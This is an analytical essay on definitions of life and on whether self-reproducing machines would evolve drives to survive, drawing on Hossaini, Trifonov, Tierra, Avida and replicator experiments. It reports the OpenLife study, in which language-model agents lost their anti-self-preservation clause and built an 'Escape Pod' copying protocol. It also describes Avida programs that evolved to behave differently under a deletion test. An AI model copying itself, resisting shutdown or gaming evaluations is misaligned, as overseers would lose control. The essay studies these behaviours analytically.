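Maturana and Varela excluded reproduction and evolution from their definition of life. They argued that a system has to exist as a distinct unit before it can be reproduced. The first cells might have been unable to reproduce. An outside force could have broken a cell in two, and if the self-making processes were spread throughout the cell, each half could have carried on. Any change that made cells divide more readily would then have spread by natural selection.

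On this account, self-maintenance came before reproduction, and an animal can still do one without the other. Mules maintain themselves but don't reproduce. Pacific salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they reproduce. So even if a machine built and repaired its own body, the argument from autopoiesis would not show that it had a reason to build a second one.

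Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that machines that seek energy and reproduce themselves are a more plausible threat than superintelligence, and that they wouldn't have to be intelligent. Bacteria are his main example. He also describes a 1998 experiment in which a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a robot could produce its own replacements, he argues, it could cause widespread harm, as smallpox and invasive zebra mussels have done.

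Hossaini uses the word "autocatalytic" both for machines that fuel themselves and for machines that make their own replacements, but these are very different abilities. The robot tortoises Elmer and Elsie could recharge themselves more than 70 years ago, but this brought them no closer to building another tortoise. Progress on robots that find their own energy is therefore weak evidence that self-reproducing robots are near.

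Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would restrict machines from taking energy directly from their environment, energy audits to look for unexpected agents on computer networks, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. These proposals have the advantage of relying on things people can measure. But the energy standards would cover a solar-powered lawnmower and miss a program that pays for its server time. An audit might find that program if it used an unusual amount of power.

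Soto and Sonnenschein, replying to Hossaini in the same journal issue, think that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency, and that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to its makers. They still favour regulating AI because of the harm its makers and users could do. Their objection does little to weaken Hossaini's warning, since zebra mussels would be just as hard to get rid of if an engineer had designed them.

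### Six agents on a budget

A Japanese team, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), tried to give software something like a metabolism in the real economy. Their paper, *OpenLife*, describes six language-model agents that ran for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Every call to a model used up some of a budget, and running out counted as death. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4, which ran locally. The agents could go online, write programs and receive payments.

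The language models retained nothing between sessions, so each agent kept its memories, rules of conduct and self-description outside the model. It received the rules and self-description each time it started, and it could rewrite them.

Masumori and colleagues built much of the tendency to persist into their agents. They organised each agent around its own persistence and gave it no other task. They started from OpenClaw, a platform whose default instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and included the words "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers removed that clause, along with a habit of staying silent when idle. They told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the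 transcripts that the agents reread.

The agents then sent far more spontaneous chat messages, which the researchers defined as messages sent when nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. The researchers think the new instructions plausibly caused much of the increase, but they had made other changes too and couldn't separate the effects. Imitation is another possible cause, since the agents now read that they were artificial life.

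Some of the agents' behavior related to staying in operation. Early on, one agent woke every five minutes at night, at a cost of a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self to wake. Later, the researchers let the agents set the interval.

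The agents also worked out ways to protect one another. After one agent ran a command with a key from an unsolicited email without checking the sender, they began recording how far they trusted each contact. They signed records of one another's memories to show that each was the same continuing agent. By Jonas's standard, an agent receives this identity from others instead of producing it for itself. They also developed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the agent's host computer had failed. Masumori and colleagues describe these systems as incomplete.

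Other activities had little to do with survival. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another made animations out of text characters.

The agents earned almost nothing, too little to keep running once their starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with a "basic income" of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, about a third of one day's allowance, for a book of sami's essays. This was the first money an agent had earned on its own, and sami noticed the sale about a day later.

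Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on phone verification and CAPTCHAs, which keep agents from opening online accounts. They also found that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it persist. This is perhaps the most useful result for our question, because the agents had a goal of persisting, or at least instructions to that effect, and still pursued it poorly.

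People created accounts, repaired failures and added tools while the agents were running, often at an agent's request. A seventh agent changed code and settings under human oversight. The researchers didn't hide the project's purpose, and several agents discussed it and suggested changes. For these reasons, Masumori and colleagues call their work "a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment". They defend the method by saying that studying how agents change their environment requires a system that can itself change. Finding out what the budget or the deleted clause contributed would require running otherwise identical agents with and without each one.

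The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. They don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because people controlled the money, watched the agents and could stop any of them.

OpenLife's budget corresponds to Boden's middle sense of metabolism, in which a creature uses a limited supply of energy for its activities. The agents did not build their computers or the language models they ran on. Rewriting their own files is a small step towards self-production, since the files shape the agent that will next rewrite them, but Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents are autopoietic. An agent that runs out of money needn't lose its files, so a later payment could restart it with its memories intact. Boden says we don't regard a frozen spore as dead if it can still revive, and an agent with an empty budget seems to be in a similar condition.

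## Trifonov's definition of life as self-reproduction with variations

Trifonov (2011), in *Vocabulary of Definitions of Life Suggests a Definition*, reduced 123 definitions to the statement that life is self-reproduction with variations, the shortest definition based on reproduction. Such a definition might already include some software, since computers copy files all the time. Hardly any machine comes close to being alive if life requires a body that builds itself, which is much harder for machines than copying. Because Trifonov's definition makes copying the essence of life, it seems more likely than most to imply that a living machine would try to multiply.

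### Counting the words

Edward Trifonov, a biologist at the University of Haifa, compared the vocabulary of other people's definitions of life. He started with about 150 definitions and had 123 left after removing duplicates. Zimmer (2012) reported that Trifonov thought the people who wrote them would probably have agreed if they could have met, although some lived two centuries apart.

Trifonov then counted the words and grouped those with related meanings. Apart from the words for life itself, he had nine groups:

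| Group | Number of words |
|---|---|
| System | 155 |
| Matter | 88 |
| Chemical | 85 |
| Complexity | 74 |
| Reproduction | 63 |
| Evolution | 48 |
| Environment | 41 |
| Energy | 40 |
| Ability | 40 |

These are counts of words, not of definitions. The "system" group has 155 words from only 123 definitions, so some definitions must have contributed more than one word to it.

Reproduction and evolution are the fifth and sixth largest groups in the table, and together they account for 111 of its 634 words, or about 18 per cent. Trifonov's definition requires both ideas, but only 18 of the 123 definitions contain both. If he had used the two largest groups instead, he would have defined life as a material system, which also describes nonliving things.

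### What self-reproduction is supposed to include

Trifonov got from the table to his definition by arguing that self-reproduction already implies much of the rest. To copy itself, a thing needs energy and a metabolism that turns raw materials into the parts of the copy. It must also be a system of some kind, or there would be nothing organised to copy. A definition that includes self-reproduction therefore doesn't need to list metabolism, energy or systems separately. Variation still has to be included, because a thing could in principle copy itself perfectly every time.

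In *Definition by Means of Indefiniteness* (2012), the biologist Yuri Zhuravlev objected that this step has nothing to do with the word counts, since Trifonov chose reproduction for how much it seemed to include and offered no measure of that. The title of Trifonov's paper gives the impression that the definition came almost directly from the vocabulary. In Zhuravlev's view, Trifonov intervened at least three times. He assumed that the 123 definitions together contained everything essential to life, he switched from counting words to judging what they include, and he turned Darwin's phrase about the origin of species, "descent with modification", into a definition of life.

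Trifonov's argument could be good whatever the counting contributed, but the phrase "implies metabolism" is unclear. When a computer virus copies itself, a power station supplies the energy and the infected computer does the work, much as a host cell does for a biological virus. Copying always uses energy, but the thing copied doesn't need its own metabolism. A machine could therefore meet Trifonov's definition without the self-building that, according to Jonas, gives an organism a goal.

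The argument also doesn't show that everything alive reproduces. A mule meets the three conditions that Trifonov left out of his definition because reproduction implies them: it is an organised system, it uses energy and it has a metabolism. But it fails the condition he kept, which is reproduction.

### Grandparents, soap bubbles and copying errors

The journal that published Trifonov's paper later printed Zhuravlev's comment and several others. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi objected that people past reproductive age are still alive. The physicist Sean Carroll made a similar point on his blog, Preposterous Universe. If someone built an organism from scratch that was as complicated and lifelike as any animal but couldn't reproduce, Carroll thought it would be silly to deny that it was alive. He compared the definition to calling a taxi "a yellow car" in a city where all taxis are yellow and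 all other cars are blue, which picks out the right cars without explaining what makes them taxis.

Some of Carroll's readers replied that a childless person's cells are still dividing. The answer in the same discussion was that the question concerned whether the person was alive, not the cells. Another reader defended the definition by pointing out that even a mule comes from an unbroken line of organisms that reproduced.

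Both defences change what the definition applies to, from an individual organism to its cells or its line of descent. Zhuravlev had complained that many of the 123 definitions confuse life with organisms, and that Trifonov didn't address the difference. The difference matters for questions about drives because an individual animal can perceive a threat and run away from it, but a line of descent can't do either, so it isn't an agent. If "life" means the line of descent, we can't infer what any individual wants from the fact that life reproduces.

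The evolutionary biologist Eugene Koonin argued that copying always involves errors, so the important thing is the error rate. Suppose one copier gets one letter in a million wrong and another gets every second letter wrong. After five rounds of copying, the first has left almost the whole text intact, while the second has left only about 3 per cent of the letters untouched. Trifonov's definition treats the two alike because both reproduce a text with variations, but they fall on opposite sides of the error threshold, the error rate above which selection can no longer maintain inherited information.

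Zhuravlev found a related problem in Trifonov's explanation of self-reproduction as the exact replication of an ideal double strand of RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information as DNA does. Under that explanation, the definition contradicts itself because it requires copying to be exact and also to produce variations. Zhuravlev added that a soap bubble that splits into two smaller ones would fit the definition. The small bubbles differ in size from the original, but they contain no instructions for making a bubble, so improvements can't build up from one split to the next. We could exclude bubbles by requiring heritable variation, which Trifonov's wording doesn't mention.

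Yair Neuman, another commentator, argued that grouping words by intuition can't yield necessary and sufficient conditions for being alive. He was right about the method, although a definition reached by a poor method could still be correct. The counterexamples are a stronger objection to the definition. Mules and grandparents suggest that self-reproduction with variations isn't necessary for being alive, at least for individuals, and soap bubbles suggest that it isn't sufficient.

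### Sorting definitions with language models

Bender and colleagues surveyed researchers whose published work was relevant to the question of what life is. They sorted the 68 answers by hand, then used language models to sort them by meaning. The respondents worked in 14 countries, 41 of them in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom, and two co-wrote the study.

Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) compared every definition with every other and scored each pair from −1, for incompatible definitions, to 1, for definitions that shared the same core. Each model scored each pair six times, so the final score was the average of 18 scores. A clustering program then merged the most similar definitions into eight groups, stopping when further merging would have combined clearly different ideas.

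The largest group, "Cognitive Autonomy", had 24 definitions, which one of the models summarised as describing a goal-directed system whose decisions ensure its continued existence. Another group, with 21 definitions, emphasised physical self-organisation. The two groups concerned with self-replication had only 11 definitions in total. The three definitions closest in spirit to Trifonov's included one by the physicist and biologist Christoph Adami: "Life is information that can replicate itself."

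In this sample, staying in existence was more central to ideas of life than copying. But a model generated the summary of the largest group to describe what most of its members had in common, and some members may not have mentioned survival at all. The groups could also fit their members poorly. The program put the botanist František Baluška, who defined life as "Living Cells and All Their Constructs", in a group called "Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems". When Bender and colleagues sorted the answers by hand, they listed him under neither replication nor thermodynamics.

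They concluded that the definitions vary continuously rather than falling into separate groups. Their method made a result like this likely, because the models scored similarity on a sliding scale and a second program turned the scores into positions on a map. The boundaries between groups were unstable. Working alone, the models produced between seven and eleven groups, and all three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54 per cent of pairs. We would expect this if the definitions really do blend into one another, but also if the models were inconsistent about borderline cases.

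A continuum of definitions is also different from a continuum between living and non-living things. People might hold a wide range of opinions about where a national border should run, even if the border itself is a sharp line. The better evidence that experts see life as a matter of degree is that about half of them said so in their answers.

One advantage of this method over Trifonov's grouping by intuition is that other researchers can repeat it with the same prompts and with different models. The three models' scores agreed well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent readers. Neuman's objection also still holds, because even careful sorting of opinions about life shows what people believe, not which conditions living things must meet.

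Some of the respondents then argued with each other by email. *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the exchange almost word for word and lists 33 people as authors. Trifonov had hoped that people with rival definitions would reach a consensus if someone brought them together. The participants in this exchange still disagreed about what the definition should be and whether one was possible or useful.

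### Doubts about defining life at all

Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, objected to Trifonov's attempt to define life, arguing that such attempts don't help anyone understand how life began. Trifonov's reply to his critics, *Navigation through Uncertainties* (2012), mistakenly credits Szostak with Gerald Joyce's definition of life. Even if Szostak had written that definition, he could have thought it unhelpful in the laboratory without contradicting himself.

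Origin-of-life researchers still disagree about whether life needs a definition. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, is inclined to agree with Szostak and suggests that it may be wiser to list the capabilities life requires. *The Origin of Life and Cellular Systems* (2025) asks how anyone can look for the origin of something without saying what it is, but accepts that experiments can proceed in the meantime. Whether a definition is needed seems to depend on the work. People looking for life on other planets need one, but *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* points out that most biologists manage perfectly well without one, even when they study viruses.

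In 2002 the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba raised a deeper doubt, that a definition is only as good as the theory behind it. Benner (2010), in *Life, synthetic biology and risk*, illustrates this with water. Chemists define water as a molecule of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but that definition makes sense only within atomic theory. Without the theory, people could still recognise water as a liquid that freezes at 0°C and boils at 100°C, but they couldn't say what it was. Cleland and Chyba thought that biologists lack a comparable theory of life, and that better wording can't make up for that.

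Such a theory is hard to develop because, as *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) notes, we know of only one example of life. We can't easily tell which properties all life must have and which ones life on Earth merely happens to have. For example, all the organisms we know of come from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so we can't learn from them whether an organism with a different history, such as one engineers built from scratch, would also tend to survive.

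The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that defining life is either impossible or pointless. An attempt to define the everyday concept of life will probably fail, because psychologists have found that everyday concepts rarely have necessary and sufficient conditions. There will be several scientific concepts of life, because astrobiologists, biochemists and artificial-life researchers need different ones, and none of them is uniquely correct.

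Machery's second point is less of a problem if researchers say which concept they mean. *The essence of life* (2016) describes a similar proposal by Lucas Mix, who suggested provisional names for different kinds of life. "Darwin life" evolves by natural selection, and "Haldane life" has a metabolism and maintains itself. A mule is Haldane life, and a self-copying program that evolved would be Darwin life without being Haldane life. *The essence of life* criticizes Mix for not using this distinction to work out what life essentially is. But the separate names help in predicting what a machine will do, because selection and self-maintenance affect behaviour differently and a machine could have either one alone.

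*Origin of Evolution versus Origin of Life* calls the line between living and non-living systems a matter of belief, not science. Even someone who accepts this can check whether a given machine copies itself and whether its copies vary.

### A virus, a molecule and a mule

Trifonov accepted that his definition extends beyond biology to "computer models, and abstract forms", and said that computer viruses are alive under it. Koh and Ling used a much longer list of conditions and reached the same conclusion about computer viruses such as Michelangelo.

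Most computer viruses probably do not meet the variation requirement in Trifonov's definition. An ordinary virus makes identical copies, and new versions appear because people rewrite the code. Some viruses scramble their code differently in each copy to hide from antivirus software, but programmers designed them to do so.

A computer virus that clearly met Trifonov's definition would not have to want anything. A simple virus has no representation of a future with more copies of itself, and if its copying instruction fails, it doesn't look for another way to spread. At most, it has an implicit goal in Goertzel's loose sense.

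A better example of self-reproduction with variations is an experiment on RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues published in 1967. Zhuravlev says Trifonov cited it in support of his definition. Spiegelman's team put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of raw materials. After the RNA had multiplied for a few minutes, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this, making 74 transfers in all. Some of the copies were missing parts of the original. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so losing those parts did no harm, and shorter molecules had an advantage because the enzyme could copy them faster. By the end, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length.

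The RNA had become much better at multiplying in a test tube, but it couldn't sense anything or represent an outcome. At most it had a narrow persistence disposition. It had lost the genes that Qβ needs to infect a bacterium and make more virus, so its line would have ended as soon as the researchers stopped supplying the enzyme. A system trying to survive would have had good reason to keep those genes, but selection removed them because molecules without them left more copies in the test tube.

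The experiment also raises the question of how much help a thing can have and still count as reproducing *itself*. Spiegelman's RNA didn't make the enzyme that copied it. People copy chain letters, often with small changes, because the letters promise good luck to those who pass them on. If this much help is acceptable, chain letters are alive by Trifonov's definition, but if it isn't, Spiegelman's RNA and computer viruses may not be alive.

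Mules show the opposite mismatch. They almost never reproduce, so an individual mule fails Trifonov's definition. Yet it looks for food when hungry, shies away from a steep drop and kicks at a dog that comes too close. It does these things in many situations, and together they look very much like a drive to stay alive and unhurt.

The mule inherited these tendencies from horses and donkeys, which do reproduce. A defender of the definition could point to this, and it is a good reason to think that reproduction was important in the history of animal drives. But that history could have produced the same tendencies in an animal whether or not it was fertile. Engineers can also give a machine some of these tendencies without any such history. The robot tortoises Elmer and Elsie went to recharge when their batteries ran low, although neither had ancestors or offspring.

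Trifonov's definition neither requires a drive to survive nor rules one out, since reproducing and avoiding danger can occur together or separately. Horses do both, computer viruses reproduce without wanting anything, mules avoid danger without reproducing, and thermostats do neither. The definition also neither requires nor rules out a drive to reproduce. An animal can produce offspring without knowing that mating leads to them, and a person can long for children and be unable to have any.

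Trifonov's definition contains two of the three conditions for natural selection, reproduction and (if the differences are heritable) variation. The third is that some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose a population has 90 programs of type A and 10 of type B. If every program makes two copies of itself in each round and then stops running, B will remain at 10 per cent. If each B makes three copies instead, B will make up more than 85 per cent of the population after ten rounds.

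We would still need to know why B made more copies. It might have been better at avoiding deletion, which would look like self-preservation, but it might have been shorter and so faster to copy, like Spiegelman's RNA. If people do the copying, B might have been the version they found most useful. When a company replaces its programs with copies of whichever version its customers like best, versions that please customers will spread, and a version that resisted being switched off might well be the first it removed.

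## How selection produces survival and copying behaviour

When customers decide which of a company's programs get copied, the programs can change greatly over the years without any of them having a goal. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives perhaps the most widely cited conditions for this kind of change: individuals in a population must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

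Trifonov's definition leaves out differences in reproductive success. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* cites a definition by the biochemist Franklin Harold that includes this condition: living things are "autopoietic systems capable of evolving by variation and natural selection".

Lewontin's conditions don't depend on how inheritance works, so they cover both genes and customs that children learn from their parents. They don't require a struggle over scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population will increase.

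Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that such evolution doesn't require reproductive success itself to be heritable, as long as some trait that affects it is. If tall individuals leave more offspring and those offspring are also tall, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer brings any advantage. Copying also doesn't have to reach any particular standard of accuracy, because offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

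### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one program in 1,000 belongs to a variant that leaves 10 per cent more offspring than the rest. The variant starts with 1 program for every 999 others, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1. If p is the variant's share of the population after t generations, then

p / (1 − p) = (1/999) × 1.1ᵗ

The variant makes up half the population after t generations, when 1.1ᵗ = 999. This gives t = ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72.5, so the variant becomes the majority in the 73rd generation. Its share grows slowly at first, reaching only 10.5 per cent after 50 generations, but it rises to 93 per cent after 100.

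No program needs foresight for this to happen. It also does not matter why the variant leaves more offspring, as long as the reason continues to apply and the offspring inherit it.

The calculation assumes a population large enough for chance differences to average out. A variant that begins as a single program may well disappear before its advantage has much effect. If each program leaves 1.1 offspring on average, and the number varies randomly in the way biologists usually assume (a Poisson distribution), the variant's line dies out more than four times in five.

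Some advantages are much larger than 10 per cent. Lewontin reports that evening primrose pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen with another. If nothing opposed this, the weaker version would become ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations.

An advantage can also depend entirely on the surroundings. Lewontin describes RNA from Spiegelman's laboratory that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical, the resistant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the resistant RNA would outnumber the ordinary RNA by more than 1,000 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

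### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Selection needs something that reproduces. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out, in general terms, how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in the same way.

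The machine therefore uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. If it used the description only as instructions, its offspring would have no description and couldn't reproduce. Adding a description of the description wouldn't help, because that would need a further description, and so on without end. The machine avoids this regress by copying the description without interpreting it.

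Von Neumann's scheme also makes heritable variation possible. If a copying error changes the part of the description that specifies the constructor, the next machine to use that description will build a different constructor and pass on the altered description. If only a machine's constructor is damaged, its offspring may be defective, but the description they inherit doesn't include the damage.

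Bedau describes von Neumann's self-reproducing pattern as the first model of artificial life. The pattern existed in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas compares von Neumann's scheme to the way living cells use DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

Von Neumann's machine contains a complete description of itself, but this doesn't give it the goal of reproducing. The description specifies how to build the parts, and the controller carries out a fixed series of steps.

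### How many copying errors selection can tolerate

If copying is too inaccurate, even a variant with a large advantage loses the traits that made it successful. The chemist Manfred Eigen analysed this problem in 1971, and a simplified version of his argument gives the error threshold, the error rate above which this loss occurs.

Suppose the best type in a population has a genome, or description, of L symbols and leaves s times as many offspring as any other type. If copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u, an offspring has no errors with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. For every offspring that another type leaves, the best type then leaves s × e^(−uL) exact copies of itself. It lasts only if this number is greater than 1, which means that

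u < ln(s) / L

If a genome has 1,000 symbols and the best type leaves twice as many offspring as the others, the limit on the error rate is ln(2)/1,000, or about 0.0007 per symbol. At an error rate of 0.0005, about 61 per cent of the best type's offspring are exact copies, so it leaves 1.21 exact copies for every offspring of another type and settles at about 21 per cent of the population. At an error rate of 0.001, only about 37 per cent are exact copies, so it leaves 0.74 for every offspring of another type and disappears, although it still reproduces fastest.

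A genome ten times as long can tolerate only a tenth of the error rate per site. Raising the reproductive advantage, s, from 2 to 4 only doubles the tolerable error rate. The formula assumes that every error removes the advantage and that later errors never restore it. Many real genomes can tolerate more errors than it predicts because some changes have no effect.

Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection generally lowers mutation rates, as Hintze notes. At a rate of zero, however, selection has no new variation to act on. A program that makes perfect copies of its own file has a mutation rate of zero from the start.

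### Evolution inside a computer

In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a computer system in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. He started it with a single program he had written, which had 80 instructions (Ray, 1995). This ancestor located its own beginning and end, reserved space for a daughter, copied itself into that space and separated from the daughter. It then reserved space for another daughter and continued in an endless loop.

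As in von Neumann's scheme, the computer ran the ancestor's code as instructions, and the program also copied it. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and Tierra removed older programs to make room for new ones. Variants that copied themselves faster tended to take over.

Then parasites evolved. One early parasite had only 45 instructions and no working copy procedure, so it copied itself by running the copy procedure in a neighbouring program's code. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so parasites multiplied quickly while they had enough hosts. Programs that resisted parasites then evolved. Ray reports that in some populations, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded.

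Selection removed the parasite's copy procedure because carrying it slowed copying while hosts were plentiful. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes for infecting bacteria for much the same reason. A parasite that planned for its line to survive might have kept the copy procedure in case the hosts died out.

Avida, a later system based on the same idea, let researchers reward programs for tasks other than copying. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but couldn't perform any logical operations. Programs that performed these operations received extra processing time, and more of it for harder operations. The hardest operation was to compare two numbers and report which of their binary digits matched.

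Programs evolved the ability to compare numbers, the hardest operation rewarded, in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only that operation, and none evolved it. The simpler operations had apparently served as steps towards it. A program that compared numbers gained time to make more copies, but nothing in the experiment required it to represent that connection. It compared numbers because ancestors that happened to do so had left more copies.

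Avida's programs also evolved behaviour that would look like deception in a person, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). To prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same input numbers and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers.

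Ofria changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the main population. Programs then evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The programs behaved as if they were trying to avoid deletion, but no program worked out what the test was for. When Ofria changed the test, programs that relied on the old inputs didn't look for another way to pass. Programs with different mutations passed, and their descendants replaced the ones that failed. The population adapted over many generations, while each program followed the code it started with.

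### Replicators from random code

The ancestors in Tierra and Avida could copy themselves because people had written them to do so. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with random code. Its simulated "soup" began with about 131,000 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a single program, and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other while they ran.

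The experiment had no fitness function, meaning no rule scored the programs or determined which to keep. Yet in about 40 per cent of runs, a program that copied itself over its partners arose and took over the soup. This could happen even when the researchers added no random mutations, because the programs altered one another's code.

Even without a fitness function, some programs had better prospects than others. A program that overwrote its partner with its own code left two copies after the meeting, and each could do the same to another partner. Copying was fairly easy because the programming language included an instruction that copies a byte from one place to another. Self-copying programs are also possible in SUBLEQ, an even simpler language, but none arose by itself in the experiments.

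*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes earlier experiments by John Koza, who found self-copying programs by random search and then evolved them further.

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers detected replicators once they had filled the soup with copies, because a repetitive soup compresses to a much smaller size. This method can't separate the appearance of the first replicator from its spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, built a detector that tests programs one at a time. It runs each program beside random noise, repeats the process with the result for five generations, and checks in several parallel trials whether most of the original bytes are still in place.

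With this detector, they found that the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million meetings, or 5 million programs tested. Drawing every byte at random took 29 million programs. Valid instructions are rare among random bytes, and drawing them half the time reduced the average to 450,000. A further adjustment that made it easier to copy to the right position reduced it to 94,000. Meetings between programs are therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although the 2024 paper had argued that they were effective.

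However, replicators could not spread without the meetings. When each program mutates on its own, a replicator has no other program to copy itself over, so it remains one program among many until another mutation breaks it. In further tests, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any meeting that assembled copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

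A replicator can therefore arise by pure luck, but its spread depends on its opportunities to copy itself. Selection favoured fast copying and the use of other programs' code in Tierra, whatever earned processing time in Avida, and overwriting a partner in the random soup. These are all persistence dispositions, but none of the experiments provides evidence that a program represented its own survival, or its copies, as an outcome to pursue.

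### Copying and staying alive

Selection favours survival only to the extent that it leads to more copies. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* lists durability among the things that make a replicator successful, along with how quickly and accurately it reproduces and how many copies it makes.

In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, a type that reproduces sooner outgrows a type that lasts longer, even though individuals of both types leave the same number of offspring. Each individual splits into two of its own type, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. The A's therefore double every day, while the B's multiply by only about 1.41, the square root of 2. A population that started with one of each would have 1,024 A's and 32 B's after ten days.

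Godfrey-Smith contrasts this with culling, in which nobody reproduces but type B individuals die of disease more often than type A, so the share of A's rises. He mostly agrees with biologists who say that culling is only part of evolution by natural selection. A population that only shrinks can become hardier on average, but it produces no new variants that could be hardier still.

The ecologist Lamont Cole calculated in 1954 that immortality can be worth exactly one extra surviving offspring a year. If a plant lives forever and adds 10 surviving offspring to the population each year, its line grows elevenfold annually, counting the parent. A plant that dies after setting seed matches this if it leaves 11 surviving offspring, and beats it with 12.

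If only one seed in 1,000 survives, though, the short-lived plant needs about 1,000 extra seeds to make up for its death, and it may do better to save some energy and live to flower again. High mortality among the young is one likely reason many trees and large animals live long and breed repeatedly.

Organisms that breed once and die, such as Pacific salmon, are at the other extreme. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, all die after their first mating season. High levels of stress hormones help fuel several weeks of intense mating but also cause the immune system to fail. A male that mated less intensely could live longer but would probably father fewer young.

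Selection among the parts of an organism can harm the organism. Lewontin describes cancer as natural selection among cells, in which some cell types reproduce rapidly and crowd out the normal ones. He also describes gene variants in mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm, although mice with two copies die or are sterile. The variants can spread for a while, despite harming the mice, because they are passed on so often.

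The same reasoning applies to programs. Suppose one program copies itself to two other computers and does nothing to stop its owner from deleting the original. Another hides from its owner and makes no copies. The second may last longer as an individual, but only the first can become common. Selection will also favour resisting deletion if it gives a program time to make more copies, but not if it gets the copies deleted too.

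### When selection produces a drive

Most of the behaviour described so far does not require a drive. The Tierra ancestor's loop worked well because memory and processing time were always available in the same form. A more complicated program that monitored its own needs and chose between ways of meeting them would have taken longer to copy and gained nothing.

A drive is more likely to evolve where a fixed routine often fails. In a hypothetical example, one type of animal always drinks at the same pond. Its lineage stays the same size in an ordinary generation but halves in a drought. A rival type gets thirsty and looks for water elsewhere when the pond is dry. The brain needed for this uses extra resources, so the rival's lineage shrinks by 5 per cent in every generation, including droughts.

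If a drought comes once in 14 generations, the thirsty type's line shrinks to 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent of its original size, and the fixed routine wins narrowly with 50 per cent. If it comes once in 13 generations, the thirsty type is left with 51 per cent and wins. Its advantage grows if droughts are more frequent or its brain carries a smaller penalty. Selection therefore favours flexibility only when the surroundings vary enough for its benefit to outweigh that penalty.

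The animal also needs an internal signal that comes early enough to guide its behaviour. Thirst works because the blood becomes more concentrated well before dehydration kills the animal, and drinking reverses the change. One signal can prompt many kinds of action, from walking to a river to licking dew off leaves. If the signal came only at the point of death, or if no available action improved the animal's condition, selection would do little to preserve a drive based on it.

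An off switch gives no such signal, so it is a difficult case for evolution as well as for individual learning. But unlike an individual, a population can adapt to the permanent switch-offs of its members. If robots that happen to move away from technicians run for longer and leave more copies, avoidance will spread, even though no robot has experienced being off. This avoidance would be a reflex at first, but it could develop into something like fear if technicians arrived in many different ways and the robots could learn which signs to watch for.

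Even where selection produces drives, they needn't be drives to survive or reproduce. An animal can be thirsty and seek water without any idea of death. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, yet people who use contraception can satisfy it without having any. Selection favours any drive that leads to more surviving copies under the conditions at the time, and the drive can persist after those conditions change.

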